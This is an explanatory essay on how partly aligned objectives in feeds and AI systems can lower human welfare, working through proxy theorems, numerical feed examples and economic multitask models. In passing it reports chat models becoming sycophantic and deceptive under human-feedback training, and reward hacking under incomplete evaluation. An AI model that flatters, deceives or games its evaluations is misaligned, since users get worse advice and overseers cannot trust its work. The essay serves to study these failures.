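# Mixed Objectives and Human Welfare: How a Partly Aligned AI System Can Harm People

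## What a mixed objective is, and what "worse than none" could mean

A mixed objective is a goal made of several weighted terms, only some of which track how well people's lives go. For example, the system behind a video feed might predict, for each video, the chance that the viewer will click, how many minutes they will then watch, and the chance that they would call the video satisfying in a survey. It would then multiply each prediction by a weight, add the results, and put the videos with the highest totals at the top.

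YouTube added these signals one at a time. By its own account, it learned in 2011 that people don't always watch the videos they click on. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon footage would open one video after another of somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. YouTube added watch time in 2012. But people also stay up late watching things they get little from, so the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict the ratings of those who don't answer. Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that YouTube still considers click-through, watch time and survey answers together.

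A recommender system is software that helps a user choose from a very large number of items by narrowing them to a few. This is roughly the definition Vendrov and Nixon give in an essay on aligning such systems with their users' values. Large recommender systems work in stages. On Instagram's Explore page, for example, methods that need little computation pick a few thousand candidates from billions, and more computationally demanding models then score those candidates (Meta, 2023).

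### The general form

Written out, the objective is a sum:

score = w1·m1 + w2·m2 + ... + wn·mn

Each m is something the system measures or predicts, and each w is a weight that sets how much that m counts. Meta's post gives a formula of this form for Explore. It adds the weighted predicted chances of a click and a like, then subtracts the weighted chance that the user will ask to see less of the same. Meta tunes the weights to trade one engagement metric against another.

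Changing the weights can reverse the order of two videos even when the videos and the viewer stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a click counts 1, each expected minute of watching 0.1, and predicted satisfaction 2. Video A has a 30% chance of a click, four expected minutes and a 30% chance of satisfying the viewer, so it scores 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.3. Video B has a 10% chance of a click, three expected minutes and a 50% chance of satisfying the viewer, so it scores 0.1 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.4 and ranks first. If the weight on satisfaction is halved, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.9, so A ranks first.

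The ratio of two weights therefore sets how much of one quantity makes up for a loss of the other. With the first set of numbers, two extra minutes of watching make up for a drop of ten percentage points in the chance that the viewer is satisfied, and enough minutes make up for any drop. A system can use a threshold instead of a weighted sum. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a paper on recommending places to go and things to do, describes a system that removes every option whose welfare score falls below a threshold, then ranks the rest by engagement. An option below the threshold is removed however high its predicted engagement. A strict threshold also removes some good options.

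The weights in real systems also change. YouTube denies having a set formula, and according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, one of its directors explained that the weighting differs between people and over time for the same person. Minutes watched may matter more on a television, for example, and a like or dislike more on a phone. The sum with fixed weights is best read as a simplified picture of a single ranking decision.

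### Welfare proxies and non-welfare terms

True welfare is how well people's lives actually go, and no term in the sum fully measures it. Some terms are welfare proxies, which are measurable quantities, such as satisfaction ratings, that designers use because they cannot observe true welfare. Non-welfare terms, such as revenue, are included for other reasons. A system is partially aligned if its objective tracks only some of what matters to people, or tracks it with the wrong weight.

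Engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits, is hard to place in either group. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Feeds* that platforms have a commercial reason to include it, because more clicking and viewing this quarter helps a platform sell advertising, and investors reward companies that deliver large audiences. Engagement also carries some information about welfare. Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher and member of the same working group, argues in the Tech Policy Press interview *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that somebody who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it. But Moehring and colleagues also quote a 2018 company note in which Mark Zuckerberg admitted that Facebook's research suggested people engage more with content the closer it comes to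 breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they did not like it.

A term's label does not show whether it is a welfare proxy or a non-welfare term. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, Instagram's feed predicts how likely a person is to "enjoy" a post, using signals that include likes, comments, reshares and time spent. The name suggests a welfare proxy, but these signals measure engagement. A more useful test is to ask what the designers would do if they learned that the term had stopped tracking welfare. If they would drop it, it was a proxy, but if they would keep it because it is profitable, it is at least partly a non-welfare term.

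Chat assistants raise the same problem. Developers collect people's judgements about which of several answers is best, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgements, which are themselves a proxy for welfare.

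### Three kinds of proxy

Proxies can miss their target in different ways, which need different remedies. The philosopher Sven Neth describes three of these ways in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

A subset proxy leaves out some of the things that true welfare depends on. For example, a step count records walking but not sleep or diet, which also affect health.

A tradeoff proxy includes everything that matters but weighs the parts wrongly. Neth describes this case without naming it. If true value is αx + βy and nobody knows α and β, one might just add x and y. For example, someone choosing a flat might score rent, light and commute out of ten each and pick the highest total, even though a long commute would make the flat a bad choice however good the light was.

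A correlated proxy measures something other than what people want, but which usually rises and falls with it. For example, a tourist might pick a restaurant by the length of its queue because queues tend to form outside good restaurants. This can mislead the tourist when a queue is long because the service is slow.

One feed can contain all of these at once. Watch time is a correlated proxy for value to the viewer. A survey about single videos is a subset proxy, because it leaves out how a whole evening of videos affects the viewer's sleep. YouTube concedes another gap in its own survey measure, which is that someone may report being very satisfied with a video that the company does not want to recommend, such as one claiming that the Earth is flat. Even if every term were sound, the designers would still have to choose the weights.

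### What happens when a system pushes on a proxy

Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely a system searches for whatever scores highest on its objective. Picking the best of a billion posts applies much stronger pressure than picking the best of ten. Pressure matters because every proxy overrates some items, and a wide search will turn up the ones it overrates most. Pressure also comes from the people around the system. Vendrov and Nixon point to the thousands of engineers, and the large share of the world's computing power, working to raise a handful of engagement metrics.

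The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no valued thing can increase without a loss in another. Neth gives an example with two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y), whose sum is true value. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, and neither good can fall below zero. The frontier is the curve where 2^x + 2^y equals 20. The point (3, 3) is inside the frontier, since 8 + 8 is 16, so both goods can still increase. The best point is on the frontier at about (3.32, 3.32), with a total of about 6.64.

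Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy past the point where true welfare begins to fall. Suppose that beauty is hard to measure and the system maximises happiness alone, starting from (3, 3) with a total of 6. At first it can raise happiness without reducing beauty, and the total climbs to about 6.58, where it reaches the frontier. Every further gain in happiness then reduces beauty, at a worsening rate, and the search ends at (4.25, 0) with a total of 4.25, even though happiness, the proxy, has risen throughout. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), whose model Neth uses, prove that, under certain conditions, such a fall must happen.

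Goodhart's law is the older, looser name for this problem, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on British monetary policy. For example, YouTube used to rank videos in search and suggestions by views. When it switched to watch time, it explained that ranking by views had rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks, and it mentioned cleavage thumbnails. Views fell by 20% immediately after the switch. Goodhart's law doesn't specify when a measure will fail or how badly, however. Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" when raising it still raises true value near the starting point, and many useful measures have that property for a while.

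### Worse than what?

The claim that a partly aligned system is worse than none combines at least three comparisons, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The most literal reading of "worse than none" compares having the system with having no system. In Neth's example, the result depends on the starting point. From (3, 3), maximising happiness alone lowers the total from 6 to 4.25, so doing nothing would have been better. From (2, 2), the same proxy leads to the same outcome, but the total rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore distinguishes the loss against the status quo, which is negative in the second case because the world has improved, from the loss against the best achievable outcome, which is about 2.4 in both cases. Much criticism of real systems establishes only the second kind of loss, showing for example that a feed could be far better, but not that people would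 be better off without it.

For a feed, it is not obvious what "no system" would be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work through a content-recommendation example that starts from a chronological or random ranking, which they suppose has high diversity and high community well-being. Moehring and colleagues think chronological order naturally rewards spam-like behaviour. A platform will look worse compared with the feed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose than with one that rewards spam. For some viewers, the relevant alternative is going to bed instead of using any feed.

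Another possible baseline is a system with only non-welfare terms, which for the feed means setting the weight on satisfaction to zero. Partial alignment is presumably better than this baseline. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company added a prediction of survey answers to a ranking built on engagement signals, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2% in tests with over 10 million users. These are Meta's own figures, and the ratings are the kind of answer that the new model learned to predict, so the results are weaker evidence about welfare than about survey answers. They suggest that a welfare proxy and a non-welfare term can rise together, at least over the range Meta tried.

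The presumption can fail. Vendrov and Nixon, who want recommender systems to be better aligned, warn that partial success might produce misalignment that is worse and harder to detect. Their example is a feed designed to spare its users bad feelings. Some anger is warranted, such as anger at a genocide or at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. A feed that reduced this anger would leave people calmer but less informed, and the satisfaction data would not show the problem. A feed optimized only for clicks would at least have shown them the news. This is an argument about what could happen, and Vendrov and Nixon later added a note calling the evidence for concrete harms from recommender systems in general "quite weak and speculative".

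The remaining comparison belongs to a different debate, about AI systems far more powerful than people. The baseline there is an AI indifferent to humans, which might destroy them as a side effect of pursuing something else. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes the natural assumption that even a little concern for people would be an improvement. It argues that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably have other preferences too, and that these would give it reasons to alter the humans, with results they would not have chosen. This outcome would be worse than indifference only if the altered lives were worse than no lives at all, which is a much stronger condition than being bad. No experiment bears directly on whether that condition would be met.

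So the answers can come apart, even for one system:

- Against no system: a feed with a survey term may leave a viewer worse off, if the alternative was sleep.
- Against only non-welfare terms: the same feed may leave that viewer better off, because it shows fewer videos that he regrets.
- Against a powerful AI indifferent to people: the feed is far better, since it has no power to destroy anyone, and this tells us nothing about a powerful AI with a similar mixture of goals.

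### Harm and exploitation

A system can harm people without exploiting them. Exploitation here means that the system gains on its objective by using people's weaknesses or dependence, at their expense. If a feed becomes less varied because nobody put variety into the score, it harms its users through neglect, without using any weakness of theirs. The feed exploits a viewer if it learns that they cannot stop watching after midnight and saves its most gripping videos for that hour, because it gains viewing time from the weakness and the viewer loses sleep.

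A system can exploit a weakness without intending to or representing it as a weakness, because a search for high scores will find whatever raises them. Neth mentions a corresponding finding that chat models trained on human feedback become sycophantic and deceptive because users like that. Such flattery counts as exploitation if the user gets worse advice than a franker answer would have given, but not if they merely enjoy a compliment.

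A system also does not need to be very capable to exploit people. Vendrov and Nixon open their essay with a remark from the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the attention economy. According to the group, people who discuss the future focus on the point where technology surpasses human capability and overlook a much earlier point, where it exceeds human vulnerabilities.

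## What happens when the objective leaves out part of welfare

A subset proxy can harm people without exploiting their weaknesses. Attention, money and screen space are limited, so a system can increase the things in its objective by taking resources from everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled this mathematically to work out when such a system leaves people worse off and what might prevent that.

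### The model

The model describes the state of the world with L numbers, or attributes, each measuring something people care about. Welfare, written U, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The function C measures the resources a state uses, and it also rises with every attribute. A state is feasible only if it uses no more than the available resources. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

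The designer can change the world only through an AI system. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. The proxy can be any continuous function that increases with each of those J attributes. The system then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

The model does not specify how the system searches, so the results apply to any optimisation method but give no estimate of how long anything takes.

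### Why omitted attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if the world settles into one state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound.

To prove this, suppose the system settled in a state where some omitted attribute was still above its lower bound. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, which does not depend on it. The system could use those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, and so score higher. The state it settled in therefore did not have the highest possible score.

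Giving the omitted attribute no weight is enough to cause this harm, even if the objective does not penalise it. Neth adds that the proof covers correlated proxies. If people care only about x and the system maximises a correlated proxy y, then x is an omitted attribute, and the system will push x to its minimum if the two compete for resources. This is one explanation of why a correlation can disappear once a system optimises the proxy.

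The proof relies on every attribute using up resources. If a more varied feed kept viewers interested enough to make up for the resources that variety uses, cutting variety would free nothing and the argument would fail. The system must also be able to change every attribute. One referee who reviewed the paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 objected that engineers build AI systems for specific, limited tasks, and that no existing system could act so broadly. This objection is weaker now that general-purpose assistants can use many tools. It still applies to a video feed, which can make people's viewing less varied but only partly influences a community's well-being. Neth accepts that a lack of control might prevent the harm, but thinks it unwise to count on this.

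Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is not always bad for an omitted attribute to end up at its minimum. In one of Neth's examples, welfare is x + 2y and the resource limit is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20. Here x is worth half as much as y and uses much more of the resource, so the best feasible state has no x, and a proxy that leaves out x does no harm.

### A feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed. The designers care about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Welfare is A + B + C + D, and the sum of the squares, A² + B² + C² + D², can be at most 100. The higher an attribute already is, the more a further increase adds to the sum of squares. Raising one from 1 to 2 adds 3, while raising it from 6 to 7 adds 13. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely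 hard, so the designers put only A and B in the proxy.

Every attribute has a lower bound of 0, because the model requires costs that rise with each attribute, and a square rises with its attribute only above zero. The system then ends at A = B ≈ 7.07 and C = D = 0. This uses the whole budget of 100, with 50 for each of A and B, and gives a welfare of about 14.1. The best feasible state has all four attributes at 5 and a welfare of 20.

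Whether a welfare of 14.1 is an improvement depends on where the feed started. Suppose it started at (2, 4, 6, 6), an invented example with little revenue but plenty of diversity and well-being. This state uses 92 units of the budget and has a welfare of 18, so the system eventually lowers welfare by almost 4.

Welfare rises at first, however. Suppose the system first uses the 8 spare units while evening out A and B, and then takes equally from C and D. Welfare rises to about 19.5 when the budget runs out, and reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls, slowly at first, and is still 16 at (7, 7, 1, 1). Finally, the system gives up the last unit of diversity and the last unit of well-being to raise A and B by only 0.07 each.

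Now suppose the feed started at (2, 2, 4, 4), with a welfare of 12. The same proxy leads to the same end state, but this time welfare rises by about 2.1. This total represents what the designers value, so it includes ad revenue, which would normally be a non-welfare term. If we count only B, C and D, welfare falls from 10 to about 7.1, so users are worse off even though the total rises.

The result also depends on how much the proxy leaves out. If the proxy is a plain sum of J attributes, the system raises each of them to 10/√J, so final welfare is 10√J:

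| Attributes in the proxy | Final welfare | Change from a start of 18 | Change from a start of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | −8.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 14.1 | −3.9 | +2.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 | −0.7 | +5.3 |
| 4 | 20.0 | +2.0 | +8.0 |

If welfare starts at 18, leaving out even one attribute lowers it. The designers' choice of attributes makes no difference, because all four count equally and take the same resources to increase. A feed that maximised only diversity and well-being would also end at 14.1, with no revenue and no engagement.

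### When the loss has no limit

Welfare in the feed can't fall below 14.1 with this proxy, because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. The loss can be much larger if an omitted attribute can keep falling. In Neth's example, where the system maximised happiness alone, the total stopped at 4.25 only because beauty could not go below zero. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise only from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total would drop to about −5.7. If beauty could fall to −100, the total would be about −95.7. The system would still lower beauty that far, because doing so would raise happiness by a tiny amount.

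Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the condition under which this happens for every incomplete proxy. Ignoring the lower bounds, the set of states that the resources allow and that have welfare of at least u must be compact for every welfare level u. Roughly, this means that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually either run out of resources or push welfare below u.

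If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy brings welfare down to any given level u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the condition fails, this result does not hold for some incomplete proxy.

The condition leads to the loss because it forces the state with the highest proxy score to have a welfare below u. The set of states with a welfare of at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest score in that set. From there, the system can lower an omitted attribute a little further and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. This gives a higher score than any state in the set can reach.

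Neth describes a case in which the condition fails. The resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, welfare is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Replacing one unit of x with one unit of y always raises welfare by 1, so a system that ignores x does just what people would want.

The two cases differ because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra welfare from spending one more unit of resources on it. In the feed, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), which is 0.25 at level 2 but about 0.08 at level 6. Under some technical assumptions, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the compactness condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. In the x + y ≤ 5 case, the sensitivities never change, so the system never reaches a point where it should switch.

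One of the NeurIPS referees thought the theorem looked deeper than it was. In the referee's paraphrase, moving very far in some direction must do great damage unless there is a way to move very far without doing great damage. The referee judged the mathematics correct but thought the assumptions already contained most of the conclusion. The criticism is fair, so anyone applying the theorem to a real system needs to check those assumptions first.

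### Neth's objections and his replacements

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. The first is that compactness does not guarantee that welfare will fall below its starting level. Theorem 2 describes what happens if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, but perhaps it can't. In the example of the feed that started at 12, the budget keeps every attribute between −10 and 10, so the set of states is compact, but welfare rises from 12 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the eventual loss in their own feed example to Theorem 2, but the loss also depends on the feed having started in a good state.

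Neth's other objection is that compactness rules out any welfare function with a floor. Suppose that welfare can never fall below some level, and set u at that level. Every state that the resources allow then has a welfare of at least u. The resource limit does not stop attributes from falling, so this set has no lower limit and is not compact. But over-optimisation can still do harm when welfare has a floor. In the example of happiness and beauty, Neth uses an S-shaped function to squeeze the total, x + y, into the range between 0 and 1. This keeps the ranking of the states the same, but compactness now fails. The best state stays at about (3.32, 3.32), and the proxy still pushes the world into the same corner. From a start of (3, 3), welfare falls from about 0.998 to 0.986.

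Neth proposes two other conditions. The first, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum in every state where welfare is as high as possible. By Theorem 1, optimising the proxy drives all the omitted attributes to their minimum, so under Minimal Balance it can't lead to the best state. The feed meets this condition, since diversity and well-being are both at 5 in its best state. Optimising the proxy therefore leaves welfare about 5.9 units below the best possible level, whatever the starting point. By Neth's reckoning, it would be worth giving up as much as 5.9 units of welfare to measure everything and optimise the right objective.

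Actual Balance instead compares the outcome with the starting state. It requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that its fall to that minimum would make things worse than at the start, however well everything else went. If this holds, Theorem 1 implies that optimising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing.

In both feeds, if one attribute is at 0, the other three can each reach at most 5.77, so welfare can be at most 17.3. The feed that started with welfare of 18 therefore satisfies Actual Balance and is certain to lose welfare if optimisation runs to the end. The feed that started at 12 does not satisfy it, and gains welfare.

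However, Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. A feed that starts at (2, 2, 6, 6) fails the condition because its welfare is 16, which is below 17.3. Its welfare still falls to 14.1, because the system minimises diversity and well-being together. In this example, any feed that starts with welfare above 14.1 loses welfare.

These conditions also assume less than Compactness about how we measure welfare. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how the states rank, while Compactness depends on the numbers we assign to the states. Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and that there is usually some reason for the way things are. For example, a university department that rewards publication counts may gain a little by accepting slightly less significant papers, but if the papers lose all significance,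 no number of them can make up for it.

Whether a real feed satisfies Actual Balance is an empirical question. The starting value may be closer to 18 if the chronological ranking the feed replaced was varied and healthy, or closer to 12 if that ranking was full of spam. Even where Actual Balance holds, it applies only to the end of the process, which a company might never reach.

### The same problem in employment contracts

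Economists found a version of this result long before anyone applied it to AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Paying for a measured task makes people put more effort into it and less into the others. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time developing students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students the answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her performance rating.

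Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful and courteous. They assume that the job is worth nothing to the owner without some care, that the builder has no preference about which task an hour of effort goes to, and that the builder is happy to do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

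Under these assumptions, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus for punctuality. With a fixed wage, the builder is willing to divide the time as the owner asks. With even a small bonus for punctuality, the builder earns extra only for time spent on punctuality, so all the effort goes there. The outcome is then worse than with no bonus, even though the owner values punctuality.

This is a clear case in which a partial incentive is worse than none. But it depends on a worker who will do some good work without a bonus. The AI system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such tendency, because its only connection to welfare is the proxy. Removing its objective would leave the world in its starting state, which is a good idea only if that state is better than the one the proxy leads to.

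Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that whether rewarding a measured task is safe depends on how it affects the unmeasured one. Suppose a school can measure basic skills perfectly but can't measure thinking skills. The best rate of pay for basic skills is the value of a little more basic teaching, minus the value of the thinking-skills teaching it displaces. If an extra unit of basic teaching is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of thinking-skills teaching worth 2 per unit, the best rate is 1 − (0.5 × 2) = 0. If the two kinds of teaching instead help each other, so that an extra unit of one adds half a unit of the other, the best rate is 1 + (0.5 × 2) = 2.

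Another of their remedies is to split the job, so one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and someone else does the rest. This works if the tasks do not share resources. It would be hard to do with a feed, where a separate system for promoting diversity would still compete with the revenue system for the same places on the screen.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the economic model to AI systems whose evaluations check only some aspects of their work. Wang and Huang prove that such a system puts less effort than is ideal into the unchecked aspects. The shortfall is smaller than in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because Wang and Huang assume that training has also given the system some of the designer's real objective. The unchecked aspects therefore keep some weight in the system's objective and usually get some effort.

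Wang and Huang also argue that the gap will grow as systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check, and 100 tools give at least 5,050. If evaluators could check five things per tool, they would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. However, these counts weight all interactions equally. Thousands of trivial unchecked items might matter less than one serious one, so a falling share of checked items does not by itself show how much harm to expect.

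### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

Putting every attribute in the objective would not solve the problem if the objective weighed them wrongly, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. It is also often impossible, because the attributes designers leave out tend to be ones they can't measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for ways to make an incomplete proxy safe.

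One way is to forbid the system from changing anything that the proxy leaves out. In the feed that started at (2, 4, 6, 6), diversity and well-being would stay at 6, and the system could raise A and B only to about 3.74 each. Welfare would rise from 18 to about 19.5. In the feed where welfare started at 12, it would rise to about 19.7. Neither feed would reach 20, but neither would lose welfare, because raising the proxy raises welfare when everything else is fixed.

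This works only if someone can tell whether each omitted attribute has changed. That is easier than knowing how much the attribute is worth, but it still requires a list of the attributes and a way to monitor each one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is difficult when the set of attributes is large and unknown.

The rule also makes sense only if nothing except the system is changing the world. A NeurIPS referee illustrated this problem with a growing tree. If the tree's height is not in the proxy, a system that must keep it constant will have to keep cutting the tree. Similarly, if a community's well-being were improving for reasons unrelated to the feed, the system would have to prevent the improvement.

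### Changing the proxy as conditions change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a designer who checks the system at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or switch the system off. These checks do not help against the worst possible system, which might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first check. The designer's best guarantee against such a system is to switch it off immediately, which achieves nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it never gives up more of an omitted attribute than its gain requires.

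With an efficient system, the designer should choose the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, those where extra resources currently do the most good. Theorem 3 guarantees that, near the starting state, any rise in this proxy also raises welfare. At (2, 4, 6, 6), the sensitivities are 0.25 for revenue, 0.125 for engagement quality and about 0.08 for diversity and for well-being. The designer should therefore choose A + B, the same proxy that eventually lowers welfare to 14.1. It is a good choice at the start, but keeping it after the feed has changed causes harm. By the time all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds.

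Theorem 3 improves welfare but doesn't necessarily lead to the best state. Proposition 5 does, by combining it with the rule about holding things fixed. At each step, the proxy contains only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and everything else stays constant. Starting from (2, 4, 6, 6), and letting the system finish each step, the feed goes through these stages:

- Revenue and diversity are in the proxy. Both end at about 4.90, and welfare rises to about 19.8.
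- Engagement quality and well-being are in the proxy. Both end at about 5.10, and welfare rises to just under 20.
- Revenue and engagement quality are in the proxy, followed by diversity and well-being. All four attributes end at 5, and welfare is 20.

This method never needs more than two attributes in the proxy at once, but the designer must be able to measure every attribute, since any of them might be needed next. The designer must also know how each attribute affects welfare and resources in every state the system passes through. Neth and one of the NeurIPS referees object that this assumes away the problem. Designers who knew that much could make true welfare the system's objective directly.

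I think a weaker version of the method survives this objection.

Comparing two attributes in the current state takes less knowledge than specifying the whole welfare function. A designer might be confident that a feed now needs diversity more than revenue, even if they can't quantify the value of either. But the guarantee requires these comparisons to be right every time. The system must also change the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up, and it must not interfere when the designer replaces the proxy.

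### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a rule that needs much less information. Designers build the best proxy they can, let the system optimise it, and stop if welfare starts to fall. They then try to build a better proxy and begin again. This resembles early stopping in reinforcement learning. Designers only have to know whether welfare is rising or falling, so they don't need to measure the omitted attributes or how far welfare has moved.

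In the feed that started at 18, the rule could work very well. If the system takes equally from diversity and well-being, welfare peaks at 20, and stopping there gives the best possible outcome. If it takes only from diversity, welfare peaks at about 19.9. Welfare might also fall from the start, so the rule does not guarantee an improvement, but stopping promptly keeps the loss small.

It can still be hard to tell whether welfare is rising or falling. Neth points out that the effects of optimisation may be delayed, and delay is especially harmful here because the decline gets steeper. If the designers of the feed noticed the fall only at (7, 7, 1, 1), welfare would already be down to 16, below where it started. They would also need to know what caused the fall. Welfare might drop because of a natural disaster while the system was doing good, or rise for unrelated reasons while the system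 was doing harm. Finally, they would need to be able to switch the system off.

The designers of a mixed objective also have to decide whose welfare to monitor. On the route where the system takes equally from diversity and well-being, the total rises from 18 to 20, but revenue accounts for more than the whole increase, and the sum of engagement quality, diversity and well-being falls from 16 to 15. A company that monitored the total would continue until it reached 20, even though a rule based on the users' welfare would require it to stop earlier.

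## What happens when every part is included but the weights are wrong

In this invented example, a system divides its effort between helping people (a) and exploiting them (e). Neither can be negative, and a² + e² can be at most 1, so beyond a certain point more of one means less of the other. The system maximises w·a + (1 − w)·e, where w is the weight on helping, and true welfare is a − e.

The feasible states form a quarter circle, and the system scores highest by moving as far as possible in the direction set by its two weights. It ends at a = w/√(w² + (1 − w)²) and e = (1 − w)/√(w² + (1 − w)²), so welfare is (2w − 1)/√(w² + (1 − w)²).

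| Weight on helping (w) | Helping (a) | Exploiting (e) | Welfare (a − e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.92 | −0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

More weight on helping always improves welfare here. But with no system, a and e would both be 0, so welfare would be 0 too. For any w below 0.5, people would be better off without the system, even if it treats them better than a system that only exploits them. A company that raised w from 0 to 0.3 could truthfully report a large improvement, but its users would still gain if the company switched the system off.

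The threshold is 0.5 only because a unit of exploitation does as much harm as a unit of help does good. If exploitation did twice as much harm, the threshold would be two-thirds. Making the system more powerful doesn't change the threshold, but it increases both the harm below it and the benefit above it. If a² + e² could be as high as 4, welfare would be −1.05 at w = 0.3 and 1.05 at w = 0.7.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the same form for the reward that trains a chat model. The reward is α times the true acceptability of an answer, plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature that raters reward but that does not make answers acceptable in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer scores 0.8 for acceptability and 0.2 for the spurious feature, while another scores 0.6 and 0.9. With α at 0.7, the rewards are 0.62 and 0.69, so the less acceptable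 answer gets the higher reward even though acceptability has most of the weight. The more acceptable answer gets the higher reward only if α is above about 0.78.

### Bad weights on good things

In the helping example, the objective rises with something people want less of. Because that weight has the wrong sign, the objective is not strictly a tradeoff proxy, which must rise with everything people value.

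Wrong weights alone can reduce welfare, even when the objective includes every attribute. In the content feed in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the highest possible welfare is 20. If the designers include all four attributes but give revenue twice the weight of each of the others, welfare ends at 18.9. With five times the weight it ends at 15.1, and with ten times it ends at 12.8, which is lower than the 14.1 that results from leaving out diversity and well-being altogether.

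Cross and colleagues work out how bad this can get in general. They imagine researchers who train a system until its value function passes some test of similarity to human values, then let it optimise the world.

The definition of an optimiser covers many kinds of search. An optimiser takes a value function to aim at, a starting probability for each state, and a level of power, k, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0 nothing changes. As k rises, the expected value of the target never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states whose value is close to the highest possible. For example, the Boltzmann optimiser multiplies the probability of a state with value g by exp(k·g), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

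A value function is η-catastrophic if optimising it eventually brings the expected value, by human standards, down to η or lower and keeps it there. It is called catastrophic, without the η, if η is the lowest level in any state. The term is weaker than it sounds, because η can be any level short of the best. A proxy that took the feed to 19 out of 20 would be 19-catastrophic. The definition is also strict in one way, because the fall must happen for every optimiser and every starting distribution. If a value function ranks a wonderful state and a terrible one joint first, it doesn't count as catastrophic, although a system that optimised it might well pick the terrible one.

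If the attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier has a welfare of η or less (Theorem 6.1).

One half of the proof shows that welfare can't end up lower than at the frontier's worst point. If the system settled at a point off the frontier, some feasible state would have more of one attribute and no less of any other. Every tradeoff proxy would be higher in that state, so the system could not have finished optimizing. It must therefore end on the frontier.

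The other half shows that a proxy can pick out any point on the frontier, including the worst. Any feasible state with more of one attribute than that point has less of another, so some of the space just beyond the point contains no feasible states. Cross and colleagues construct a surface through that space that touches the feasible states only at the chosen point. They then build an increasing function that has the same value everywhere on the surface and lower values at all other feasible states.

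With η set to the welfare of the starting state, the theorem shows whether a tradeoff proxy could be worse than no system. In the feed, the lowest welfare on the frontier is 10, which occurs when one attribute is at 10 and the other three are at 0. Some proxy that includes all four attributes would therefore leave the feed worse off if it starts with a welfare above 10, but none would if it starts below 10.

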